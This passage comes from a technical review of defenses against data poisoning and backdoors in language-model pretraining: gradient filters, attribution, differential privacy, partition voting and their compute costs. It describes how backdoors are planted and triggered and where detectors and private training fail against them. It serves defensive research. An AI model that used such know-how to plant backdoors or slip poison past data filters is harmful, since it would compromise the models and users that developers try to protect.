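It is less clear that the signal would exist in pretraining. In these attacks, a poisoned example has the right answer followed by an extra phrase with a misleading link. Each output token adds one direction to the last layer's gradient, so the extra phrase allows more directions than a one-word answer could have. Some of the difference in entropy may therefore come from length. In pretraining, the model has to predict hundreds or thousands of tokens per document, so clean documents might have high entropy too. The automatic threshold is another weakness. GradSentry sets it at a valley between a clean and a poisoned peak in the distribution of scores, but 250 poisoned documents among 155 million wouldn't produce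 a visible peak. GradSentry would then fall back on a fixed cutoff, which Zhao and colleagues chose from fine-tuning data. They tested only fine-tuning and leave pretraining to further research.

Another filter starts from known examples of bad behavior. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compress each training example's gradient and rank the examples by how well their gradients match those of unsafe responses. To reduce computation, they use only the last four blocks of the network and store 64 numbers per layer. They processed 939,343 post-training examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. Removing the 20% that best matched unsafe responses made the resulting models harder to jailbreak, reducing one attack's success rate by up to 22%.

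Reddy and colleagues also tested a case in which the harm isn't apparent from the topic. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. They collected harmful answers from two such models and checked whether the gradients of 6,000 insecure code examples matched those answers better than the gradients of 6,000 secure ones. The AUROC was 0.604 for one model, not far above chance, and 0.865 for the other.

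Even with the better result, an AUROC of 0.865, a filter would flag a lot of clean data. It would flag about 10% of the clean data to catch 60% of the poison, and about 78% to catch 99%, assuming the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width (calculated). The test was also easier than the task in pretraining, because Reddy and colleagues had a model that already showed the harm and could collect examples of it. A pretraining team facing an unknown backdoor has neither such a model nor such examples. These experiments, too, covered only fine-tuning data.

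### Can documents be judged one at a time?

The filters above give each document its own score, which assumes that a document's danger doesn't depend on the other training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where it depends heavily on that data.

In one experiment, researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for prompts that contained a certain user name. The outputs contained only numbers. A second copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these poisoned lists never answered in German, even when a prompt contained the name. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other prompts without the German instruction, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name and never when it didn't. Longer training doesn't explain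 this, because a model trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still never answered in German. A model trained on 20 times as many poisoned lists did so at most 4% of the time.

The effect also appeared when the training data showed the behavior more openly:

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Triggered behavior, poison alone | Clean examples added | Triggered behavior, mixture |
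|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, German answers | 5,000 | 0% | 100,000 | 72.0% |
| Outdated bird names, 19th-century persona | 600 | 8.1% | 20,000 | 71.9% |
| Mislabeled digits with a patch, small image classifier | 500 | 9.8% | 9,000 | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German. Training favors small changes to the model, and because the task is a much larger part of each example than a single name, linking German to the task takes a smaller change. The test questions contain the name but no number task, so no German appears. Clean lists show the task without German. That rules out the task and leaves the name as the explanation. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the behavior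 that appears in response to the trigger is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

where q, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, and the constants a and c describe the model's resistance to linking the behavior to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. For 5,000 poisoned examples, L is then about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples (calculated). The formula also implies that clean data can't make up for too little poison, and Qwen3-8B in fact needed about 500 poisoned lists.

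Similarity also matters in the experiments. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with general instruction data, the German answers disappeared. A web crawl contains clean text that resembles almost anything an attacker might write, so it would often provide the contrast.

This is a fine-tuning result, though, and the German experiment went through the data ten times. Clarke and colleagues didn't test pretraining. They also report that adding clean data weakens the backdoor again once batches average less than one poisoned example, which is normal in pretraining. The effect also isn't universal, since Souly and colleagues taught Pythia its language switch with batches that contained only poisoned text. The finding undermines the practice of clearing suspicious documents by training a small model on them alone and seeing whether anything bad happens, but it doesn't show that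 pretraining backdoors depend on clean data.

Reading the documents may not reveal poisoning either. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models that learned a secret response to a secret prompt, though neither appeared in the training data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made poisoned fine-tuning data with no visible sign of its purpose. The poison survived eleven data-level defenses, including spectral signatures and activation clustering.

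### Starting from a group or a known backdoor

A defender could still compare documents with one another. Documents that teach the same backdoor should have gradients that point in similar directions, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger could search compressed gradients like those of Reddy and colleagues for groups that are unusually similar. Clean documents on a shared subject would also form such groups, so a person or another model would have to examine them. The text that a group's documents share would suggest possible triggers. The defender could then fine-tune a small model on the group, mixed with similar clean documents because of what Clarke and colleagues found, and test those triggers on it. This proposal has not been tested for pretraining.

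The evidence is better for attribution that starts from a discovered backdoor. Once a user or tester finds a prompt that triggers the behavior, the defender has the validation example that was missing before. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests RepT, a method that traces gradients through the model's internal representations, on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned. Starting from a triggered prompt, RepT found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Standard gradient methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) presents CodeTracer, which traces malicious code suggestions to the fine-tuning examples behind them without using gradients. It builds a fingerprint of what the malicious suggestions have in common and searches the data for it.

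The search is much harder in pretraining because poisoned documents are much rarer. One example in 20 was poisoned in the RepT test, compared with one document in 620,000 if an attacker plants 250 among 155 million. Results from Wang and colleagues give some idea of how precise the search can be. They had another model write new texts based on a Wikipedia passage in the training data, then ranked about 320,000 training texts by their value for predicting each new text. The original passage ranked first for close paraphrases. For texts that shared only its topic, it ranked about 142nd on average, compared with around 20,900th in a keyword search. Gradients can therefore find a source that shares hardly any words with the behavior. But at the same relative rank among 155 million documents, the source would be about 69,000th (calculated), and the defender would have to inspect every document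 ranked above it.

Research on attribution for pretraining also suggests caution. *Under the Influence*, which describes itself as the first systematic evaluation of influence functions for language model pretraining, reports that the top-ranked examples are relevant on average but don't always have the property in question.

The results in *Under the Influence* (2026) also vary with model size, the behavior studied and the approximation used. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) identifies redundancy as one cause of poor attribution, and 250 documents that all teach the same thing are highly redundant, so removing any one of them would change little. It also notes that keyword search beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measures influence from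 saved checkpoints without any query, so its method would not need a triggered example. But a measure of general influence may miss documents that affect the model only when a rare trigger is present.

If the trigger is a rare string, a defender who has discovered it doesn't need gradients, because a text search will find every document that contains it. Attribution is more useful when the trigger is common text, as in some of the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, so a search returns mostly clean documents.

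*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution is distinctively useful for explanation, which suits an investigation after the fact. If the developer then retrains from an earlier checkpoint without the poisoned documents the investigation found, it needn't have found them all, because the remaining ones may be too few to plant the backdoor again.

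## Can training limit what any 250 documents teach the model?

A detector has to pick a few hundred poisoned documents out of many millions. A developer could instead limit how much any small group of documents can change the model, without knowing which ones are poisoned. This requires neither labels nor training on the same document more than once, so in principle it suits one-pass pretraining. Differentially private training limits this influence by capping each example's effect and adding noise. Deep Partition Aggregation does so by splitting the data among many models and combining their predictions by vote.

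### Clipping a batch and clipping a document

Most pretraining runs already use gradient clipping, but the usual kind offers little protection. It averages the gradients of all the documents in a batch and shrinks the average if its length exceeds a threshold. This shrinks every document's contribution by the same factor, so a poisoned document keeps its share of the update. The only limit on one document's contribution is the limit on the whole update.

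In the *OPEN-1B* run, clipping changed only 0.16% of steps once training had settled. *Apertus* (2025) describes models trained with a much lower clipping threshold, which took effect at almost every step, but that clipping also treated all documents in a batch alike.

Per-example clipping shrinks each example's gradient separately before averaging, so one unusual document can't dominate a training step. Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, found that it improved the training of an image classifier even after accounting for the extra computing time. Computers often process a large batch in several pieces, so for a small GPT-2 model they clipped the gradient of each piece instead of each example. This improved training with almost no extra computation.

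They weren't studying poisoning, and gradient clipping alone would probably do little against a careful attacker. Clipping reduces a poisoned document's influence relative to clean ones only if its gradient is unusually large. Documents containing random characters may have such gradients, but there is little reason to expect them from a false statement in ordinary prose. Even after clipping, 250 gradients can add up if they point in the same direction.

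### Adding noise

Differential privacy was invented to stop a trained model from revealing whether a particular record was in its training data. The standard training method, DP-SGD, clips the gradient g of each example to a maximum length C, adds up the clipped gradients of the B examples in a batch, and adds random noise:

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)g_i+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

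The noise multiplier σ sets the amount of noise relative to the most that one example can contribute. More noise hides each example better but slows learning.

The result is a mathematical guarantee about the whole training run. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let O be any set of possible trained models. As *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) sets out, a training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

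$$\Pr[A(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in O]+\delta$$

For a defender, O can be the set of models that contain a particular backdoor. The formula then limits how much one poisoned example can raise the chance of ending up with such a model. The smaller ε and δ are, the stronger the limit. For datasets that differ in k examples, a standard result called group privacy gives

$$\Pr[A(D)\in O]\le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in O]+\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

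The limit therefore weakens exponentially as the attacker adds examples.

Google has pretrained a language model this way from start to finish. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain several short documents or part of a long one. The published batch size and number of steps imply about 53 trillion tokens of training on a 13-trillion-token dataset, or roughly four passes (calculated), so this wasn't a single-epoch run.

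Suppose that clean training would produce a model with a certain backdoor one time in a million. The following limits are calculated from VaultGemma's ε and δ:

| Poisoned sequences | Highest possible chance of the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 7 or more | No limit |

For 250 sequences, the exponent kε is 500, and e⁵⁰⁰ is about 10²¹⁷. A probability can't exceed 1, so the guarantee gives no useful limit. The bound is even looser for 250 documents as long as those of Souly and colleagues, which would fill at least 410 sequences. VaultGemma's data mixture could also include a document up to seven times, and repeated copies count as separate sequences under its guarantee.

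Noise doesn't mask the effect of a large group of poisoned sequences because their similar gradients add up, while random noise partly cancels. Over VaultGemma's 100,000 steps, the noise in any one direction adds up to about 194C. Training would use 250 poisoned sequences about 1,020 times in total, and each use could move the model up to C in the same direction, for a total of 1,020C. This rough calculation ignores the optimizer and the effect of clean text, and it assumes that all the poisoned gradients point the same way. If only a fifth of each gradient lay in a shared direction, the noise would be about as large as the signal, and the backdoor might not form.

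### Poisoning models that have no useful guarantee

An attack can fail even when the guarantee is too weak to rule it out. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019), an early theoretical study, reported that private training resisted attacks better than its bounds predicted.

In the most relevant test on a language model, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (*Amulet*, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open model, to classify 67,349 short texts as positive or negative. They inserted a trigger into some of the texts, and the table shows how often it then produced the attacker's label.

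| Poisoned texts | Ordinary training | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

With 67 poisoned texts and ε = 8, the exponent kε is 536, so the formal guarantee provides practically no protection, even less than VaultGemma's does for 250 sequences. The attack still failed almost completely. Private training seems to have raised the number of examples needed for a reliable backdoor from 67 or fewer to more than 673. It lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points at ε = 8 and by up to 7.6 points at ε = 1.

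Waheed and colleagues suggest that clipping and noise suppress a handful of outliers but not thousands of poisoned examples, because the thousands share a gradient direction, which a limit on individual examples doesn't constrain. That fits the calculation above, but it doesn't show whether 250 documents would be suppressed in pretraining. The model in this test had already been trained on English and had to learn only a choice between two labels, on a dataset a tiny fraction of the size of a web crawl.

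How well DP-SGD blocks backdoors in image classifiers depends heavily on the training settings. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, found that it stopped attacks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST when little of the training data was poisoned. The result varied with the noise, the clipping threshold, the optimizer and the learning rate, which they think explains why earlier studies disagreed. In one setting with a low learning rate, a lot of noise and tight clipping, the attack did surprisingly well. They suspect that the model could barely learn ordinary images but still picked up the simple, repetitive trigger. The same failure in pretraining would leave a team with a less capable model that still has the backdoor.

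No one appears to have published a test of a backdoor in a language model pretrained with differential privacy. Studies of memorization offer a rough substitute, because a model that recites a repeated passage has also learned from a small group of sequences. The VaultGemma team gave their model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no memorization.

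Diwan, Wang and Alabi point out in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that random samples mostly appear only once in the data. They tested 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, and VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, including a cryptographic hash that a model can't plausibly guess. Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same data mixture without differential privacy, completed 10.9%. Private training therefore reduced memorization of often-repeated text by about 30%. It is unknown how often these passages occur in VaultGemma's much larger dataset, so the result doesn't show how many documents must contain a passage before a privately trained model memorizes it.

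### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Another approach, which uses no noise, is to split the training data into k parts, train a separate model on each, and return the answer that gets the most votes (Levine and Feizi, 2020, *Deep Partition Aggregation*). A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example's content into a number, decides which part each example goes into. Adding an example therefore changes only one part, and at most one model's vote.

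Suppose the winning answer gets n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂. A poisoned model can switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The winner is therefore safe against any set of up to

$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

added or removed examples, where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Changing an existing example counts as two, because it removes one and adds another. Unlike a test against known attacks, this certificate holds for every possible attack of that size, including ones that nobody has thought of.

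A lead of more than 500 votes certifies an answer against 250 added documents, however ties are broken. Such a lead requires more than 500 models, even if they all agree. If a developer divides 260 billion tokens among 500 models, each gets about 520 million. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, less than a twentieth the size of the smallest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned (calculated).

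How much such small shares hurt depends on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi trained 1,200 models on about 50 images each. The vote was right 95.9% of the time, and for half of the test images, the correct answer was certified to survive adding or removing up to 448 training images. On CIFAR-10, 50 models reached only 70.2% accuracy, and half of the test images were certified against just nine changes. Using 250 models reduced accuracy to 55.7% and the number of certified changes to five, because the models became so inaccurate that they rarely agreed by a wide margin. Predicting web text surely needs more data than recognizing digits.

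Voting is also harder for text because a sentence often has several reasonable next words. Good models therefore split their votes, and the lead is small even without an attack. A long answer requires a new vote for every token. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) calls Deep Partition Aggregation "fundamentally ill-equipped" for this kind of generation. It proposes Targeted Partition Aggregation, which calculates how many training examples an attacker would have to poison to produce one specific harmful token or phrase, rather than certifying that the output stays the same.

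A made-up example shows why this is easier. Suppose 1,000 models cast 400, 350 and 250 votes for three harmless words and none for a harmful one. Changing 25 votes is enough to tie the first two words, so the ordinary certificate is very weak. But an attacker would have to change 250 votes for the harmful word even to tie for first place. However, the defender has to name the harmful output in advance, so this can protect against a list of dangerous commands but not against an unknown backdoor. Certifying against 250 documents also still requires hundreds of models.

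A developer who gives up the certificate could use far fewer models. If a secret hash function splits 260 billion tokens into five parts, 250 poisoned documents become about 50 per part, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant the gibberish backdoor, and each model still gets 52 billion tokens. Perhaps none of the five would learn the backdoor. An attacker could respond by supplying 1,250 documents, so five parts raise the attacker's costs about as much as a detector with 80% recall. (These figures are calculated, and the idea is untested for pretraining.)

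Some evidence from images suggests that voting can work without a certificate. Razmi and colleagues also tested PATE, a privacy method in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote on labels for a final "student" model. It worked best without the privacy noise and when the student learned only from images on which enough of the 200 voting models agreed. The developer ends up with one model instead of 200. But the student's training images came from a separate public set, and a student language model would need a large amount of separate public text.

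### Backdoors and rare facts

Any rule that stops a model from learning a backdoor from 250 documents may also stop it from learning a fact that appears in only 250. In announcing Google's VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) describe this as the intended effect of the model's privacy guarantee. VaultGemma essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in a single training sequence, but it can generally provide one that appears in many.

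VaultGemma's benchmark scores show how much this reduces performance. The comparison models are Gemma 3 1B, which the VaultGemma team treat as its non-private counterpart, and GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
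| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |

VaultGemma's score on TriviaQA, which mainly tests recall of facts, is just over a quarter of Gemma 3's. On questions about social situations, the two models are only three points apart.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had these models write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with about 50% for both Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B. The larger GPT-2 model scored 39.1%, even though Wikipedia's articles on these topics appeared after its release. VaultGemma made false statements about what it hadn't learned instead of leaving it out.

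Ramesh and colleagues trained copies of a small GPT-2 model on invented facts for 15 epochs to find out how often a fact has to recur for the model to learn it. Without noise, a pretrained copy learned facts that appeared only once per epoch. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none, not even those that appeared 60 times per epoch, or 900 times in all. A copy that started from random parameters needed 450 repetitions even at ε = 1,311, which provides almost no privacy.

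These thresholds won't carry over to VaultGemma, whose batches of about 518,000 sequences dilute the noise far more. They are also imprecise, because there were only five facts at each frequency. But they show that a limit can easily keep a model from learning facts mentioned several hundred times.

Held-out loss might not reveal the damage. In fine-tuning experiments with a 6-billion-parameter model, the privately trained version often had lower perplexity on an article's text than the ordinary one, yet made fewer correct claims about the topic. A developer using such a defense would need to test the model's rare knowledge directly.

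*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) offers a theoretical reason for the trade-off. It conjectures that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, no method trained on N examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones. The paper also shows that Deep Partition Aggregation, used with the best learner, comes within a constant factor of this limit.

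If a fact appears in m of N documents and a model learns it after r mentions, the learner needs about n = rN/m randomly chosen documents to see r mentions, so the limit is N/n = m/r. If a fact has 250 mentions and takes ten to learn, the model could learn it despite at most about 25 poisoned documents that contradict it. A general skill, such as continuing a passage in fluent English, takes a much smaller share of the corpus to learn, so its limit is far higher. (This application of the limit is a calculation, not a published result.) A defense could therefore keep a model fluent when a trigger is present, but only by giving up much of the model's rare knowledge.

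If backdoors were harder to learn than rare facts, a developer could set a limit that blocks the backdoors but still lets the model learn the facts. No study seems to have planted a backdoor and equally rare facts in the same model and measured which disappears first as noise increases. The form of the documents doesn't distinguish backdoors from facts, because Hu and colleagues wrote their most effective poison as plain statements of fact.

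The number of independent authors might better separate true facts from poison. A true fact with 250 mentions usually comes from many people, whereas one attacker may have written all 250 poisoned documents. Differential privacy can use this difference if the protected unit is everything by one author instead of one sequence. With one attacker, k would then be 1 instead of 250, and ε = 2 would again meaningfully limit what the documents can teach the model. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting whole users where data maps clearly to users. Most web pages have no such mapping, and an attacker can pose as many authors.

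## How much computation would these defenses add?

Developers usually estimate the computation needed to train a language model as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the number of additions and multiplications. For each token, the forward pass, which calculates the loss, uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2N operations. The backward pass, which calculates the gradient, takes about twice as many. (Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N counts only those.)

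The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, which works out to about 2 × 10²² operations. Scoring the whole corpus once with a model of that size would add a third to that total, because scoring requires only the forward pass. By the same formula, training Olmo 3 took about 56 times as many operations as training the 13-billion-parameter model. One scoring pass over Olmo 3's data could add about 16 days to its roughly 47 days of training.

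### What the image defenses cost

Gao and colleagues measured how long ABL, DBD and ASD take to train a classifier. The table gives their average times in hours.

| Dataset | ABL | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 12.7 | 2.8 |
| GTSRB | 0.6 | 10.7 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 1.1 | 62.0 | 7.5 |

ABL adds little computation when training an image classifier. Li and colleagues measured about 230 seconds for its isolation step on CIFAR-10, less than 10% of the 40 minutes that 100 epochs of ordinary training took. In tests by Gao and colleagues, ABL ran for 95 epochs and the undefended classifiers for 200, so ABL probably took less time than ordinary training. But a full ABL run took about 0.9 hours for only one setting of the threshold γ. Trying all six settings would take about 5.3 hours, nearly twice as long as ASD.

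DBD's times are higher than necessary because Gao and colleagues ran its self-supervised stage for 1,000 epochs, while Huang and colleagues report that 100 are enough. Using 100 epochs would cut the measured 12.7 hours on CIFAR-10 to about 5.2 (calculated). *Training with More Confidence* (2022) reports a similar time for DBD, 18,988 seconds (about 5.3 hours), compared with 3,150 seconds (about 0.9 hours) for the defense it proposes. Gao and colleagues shortened DBD's last stage from 190 epochs to 25 by adding ASD's meta-split, and attack success stayed below 4%.

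These defenses are practical for classifiers because ordinary classifier training already goes through the data 100 or 200 times. A 100-epoch defense adds no computation when it replaces 100 epochs of ordinary training, but for a model normally trained for one epoch, it takes as much computation as 100 training runs.

### The options compared

The middle column of the next table gives each option's extra computation, calculated as a multiple of the 13-billion-parameter run. The last column gives the closest published measurement, if there is one.

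| Option | Extra cost in training runs (calculated) | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Recording each document's loss during training | Almost 0 | – |
| Re-scoring the corpus with saved checkpoints | 0.33 per checkpoint | – |
| ABL's schedule, applied literally | 80 to 100 | Isolation adds under 10% on CIFAR-10 |
| ASD's schedule, applied literally | About 200 | 3.1 times as long as ABL on CIFAR-10 |
| Proxy with 600 million parameters, full corpus | 0.06 | – |
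| Per-example gradients | 0 to 0.33 | 11% more time for a 13-billion-parameter model on four processors |
| Five models of full size, each on a fifth of the data | 0, but answers cost five times as much | – |
| Finding the poison after training, then retraining | 0.6 to 1 | – |

ABL's first two stages make 80 passes over all the data. Its last 20 epochs add little computation if they use only the isolated examples, or 20 more passes if they use all the data. ASD makes 120 training passes and scores the whole dataset before each one, which takes as much computation as 40 more training passes. Its meta-split adds a trial epoch and a second scoring in each of the last 30 epochs, which adds the equivalent of another 40 passes. In single-epoch pretraining, one pass is a full training run, so even ABL's first two stages would take as much computation as 80 runs, which no developer would spend to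 protect one.

Re-scoring takes far less computation, but the amount is still large at full size: comparing losses at two checkpoints adds two-thirds of the computation of a training run. A developer could reduce this by re-scoring only a sample, but a 10% sample would contain only about 25 of 250 poisoned documents. Running a test that needs less computation first, and re-scoring only the documents it flags, would include more of the poisoned documents if that test works.

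Splitting the data among five models adds no training computation because each model trains on only a fifth of the tokens. However, generating answers takes more computation because all five models have to run for every token. After about 195 billion tokens of use, the extra computation equals another full training run (calculated). Certified protection against 250 poisoned documents would take more than 500 models, which would have to be tiny.

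### Per-example gradients at scale

Clipping or comparing the gradients of individual examples requires extra work, because ordinary training needs only their sum. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FlashDP*, measured how much this work slows down private training. Their table of results includes GPT-2 models of three sizes on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. These are the speeds for one sequence at a time, as a share of ordinary training speed:

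| Method | Small GPT-2 | Large GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opacus, which stores every gradient | 32% | 43% |
| GhostClip, which calculates gradients twice to save memory | 20% | 46% |
| BK, a faster method of the same kind | 54% | 69% |
| FlashDP, which calculates each gradient once and clips it on the chip | 64% | 89% |

Counting operations would not predict these differences, because much of the time goes into moving data in and out of memory. Calculating the parameter gradients a second time should increase the number of operations by at most a third, yet GhostClip ran at a fifth of normal speed on the small model. Opacus also needed up to 61% more memory than ordinary training, and it failed on the large model with four sequences at a time, a batch size that ordinary training could handle.

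FlashDP used no more memory than ordinary training and reached 90% of its speed with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on four processors. This suggests that per-example clipping has acceptable overhead, although a test on four processors leaves out much of the communication in a real pretraining run. FlashDP also clips each layer's gradient separately, which limits a document's influence somewhat differently than clipping the whole gradient does. If the defender only wants to compare gradients, Wang and colleagues' method for valuing training data adds almost no running time, given enough memory.

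The noise in private training adds much more computation than the clipping, because the model needs very large batches to learn despite the noise. *VaultGemma* describes a run on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, with 64 rounds of gradient calculations for each update. The developers shortened the training sequences to 1,024 tokens to make such batches feasible. Their run took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND formula, nearly 16 times as many as the 13-billion-parameter run, although their model had only 1 billion parameters.

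### A smaller model as the detector

A proxy model is the obvious way to save computation. Training one with 600 million parameters on the full 260 billion tokens takes 4.6% of the computation of the 13-billion-parameter run, and each scoring pass over the corpus takes 1.5%. Even repeated training passes are conceivable, since ten epochs, the shortest isolation stage that Li and colleagues tested for ABL, would take 46% of the main run's computation.

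Training the proxy on a random 5% of the corpus would save more compute, but the sample would almost certainly contain too few poisoned documents for the proxy to learn the backdoor. The sample would have 13 billion tokens, about the usual amount for a model of this size, and training on it would take only 0.23% as much compute as the main run. Scoring the full corpus afterward would take more than six times as much compute as the training. The sample would include only about 12 of 250 poisoned documents, and models of the same size did not learn the gibberish backdoor from 100. Loss can reveal learning that is too weak to affect behavior, but nobody has shown that it does so after a dozen documents scattered through pretraining.

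To encounter more than 100 of the 250 poisoned documents, the proxy has to train on more than 40% of the corpus, and to encounter all of them it has to train on the whole corpus. A proxy for backdoor detection therefore saves computation by having fewer parameters, not by training on less data. A small model that judges writing quality, by contrast, can learn from a sample because nearly every document provides some evidence about quality.

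A developer could use a crude filter to choose the 5% instead of sampling it at random. If the filter put 80% of the poison into the selected part, the proxy would train on 200 poisoned documents with the same 0.23% of added computation. That might be enough for it to learn the gibberish backdoor. But a crude filter would have trouble finding poison written in ordinary prose.

Making the proxy smaller saves more computation. Training a 65-million-parameter model on the full corpus would take 0.5% of the computation used for the main run. Graf and colleagues shifted the preferences of a model this small, but it trained on only about a hundredth as much text as this proxy would. The agent backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted were weaker in smaller models, so a proxy could miss a backdoor that the full-size model would learn.

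### Costs that operation counts miss

Storage is a minor problem if the defender keeps only losses. The 13-billion-parameter run covers about 155 million documents, and one four-byte number for each takes up 0.6 gigabytes. Keeping the loss of every token, which would help to find a short poisoned passage, takes about 520 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is still manageable, and each processor can write its own losses to disk without waiting for the others. The training code has to keep track of where each document begins and ends within the training sequences. Full gradients are another matter. Each would take up 26 gigabytes, and all of them together 4 exabytes, or 4 billion gigabytes. A defender has to use them immediately or compress them heavily. (All these sizes are calculated.)

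Large runs divide each batch among hundreds of processors, which then combine their gradients. Making the processors wait for one another more often slows the whole run. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that a run on 256 and later 512 processors sped up significantly when each processor handled 16 small batches instead of 8 before synchronizing. A defense that needs smaller batches, or has processors exchange information about individual documents, would tend to slow training by making processors wait more often.

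A defense can slow training much more than its added arithmetic suggests. *MSign* (2026) presents an optimizer that occasionally performs an extra calculation to keep training stable. This calculation slowed training far more than predicted from operation counts, because processors had to wait for results from others, the extra step interrupted a fast routine for the model's attention layers, and some processors sat idle. Performing the step less often reduces the average slowdown, and a defender could similarly check documents less often, in large groups.

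*Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports a similar gap, in a much smaller setup of one machine with eight processors, between the speed of the training step and the speed of the whole run, which includes loading data and saving checkpoints. The gap widened considerably during one stage because a data selector was scoring examples as training went on. The machine trained a sparse 120-billion-parameter model at 17,000 to 18,000 tokens per second. At that rate, 260 billion tokens would take about 170 days (calculated), and a 10% slowdown would add more than two weeks.

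False positives also add computation. Suppose a defense calculates each document's loss during training and skips the backward pass for suspicious ones. If it wrongly skips 10% of the text, replacing that text with new documents adds only about 4% to the computation, for the wasted forward passes. If it skips half the text, much as DBD and ASD discard half the labels, it adds a third and requires a corpus twice as large. A developer who has no more text could repeat some of the text that the defense kept.

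### Finding the poison too late

A detector that works only after the model has learned the backdoor may not identify the poison until training is nearly over. The developer can then return to an earlier checkpoint, remove the detected documents and train again from there. With 250 poisoned documents scattered at random, the first appears on average after 0.4% of the run, so almost no checkpoint is completely clean. But the checkpoint doesn't have to be clean if the final model is trained on too few poisoned documents to learn the backdoor.

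Let f be the share of the run completed at the checkpoint and r the detector's recall. The model has already seen 250f poisoned documents, and the detector misses a share 1 − r of the rest, so the final model sees about

$$250\,\bigl(1-r(1-f)\bigr)$$

If the limit is 100, as in the gibberish experiments, a perfect detector allows the developer to return to the point 40% of the way through, which means repeating 60% of the run. With 90% recall, the developer has to go back to the one-third point and repeat 67%. With 60% recall, only a full restart is enough, and with less than that, even a full restart leaves more than 100 poisoned documents. (These figures are calculated, and other backdoors may need fewer documents.)

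Early detection saves a lot of computation. If the developer finds the poison halfway through training and the detector has 90% recall, returning to the one-third point wastes only a sixth of a run, provided the detector also screens the remaining data.

Restarting from a checkpoint is technically routine, but the developer has to save the optimizer's state (the running averages it uses to adjust each step) along with the parameters. For a 13-billion-parameter model, such a checkpoint takes about 156 gigabytes at the usual precision, so 20 of them take about 3 terabytes. The developer also has to repeat any post-training already done.

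Fine-tuning against a known backdoor takes far less computation than retraining, but it may leave other backdoors from the same attacker in place. Retraining without the attacker's documents would remove those backdoors too, if the developer can find enough of those documents.

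## How much poison does ordinary data filtering remove?

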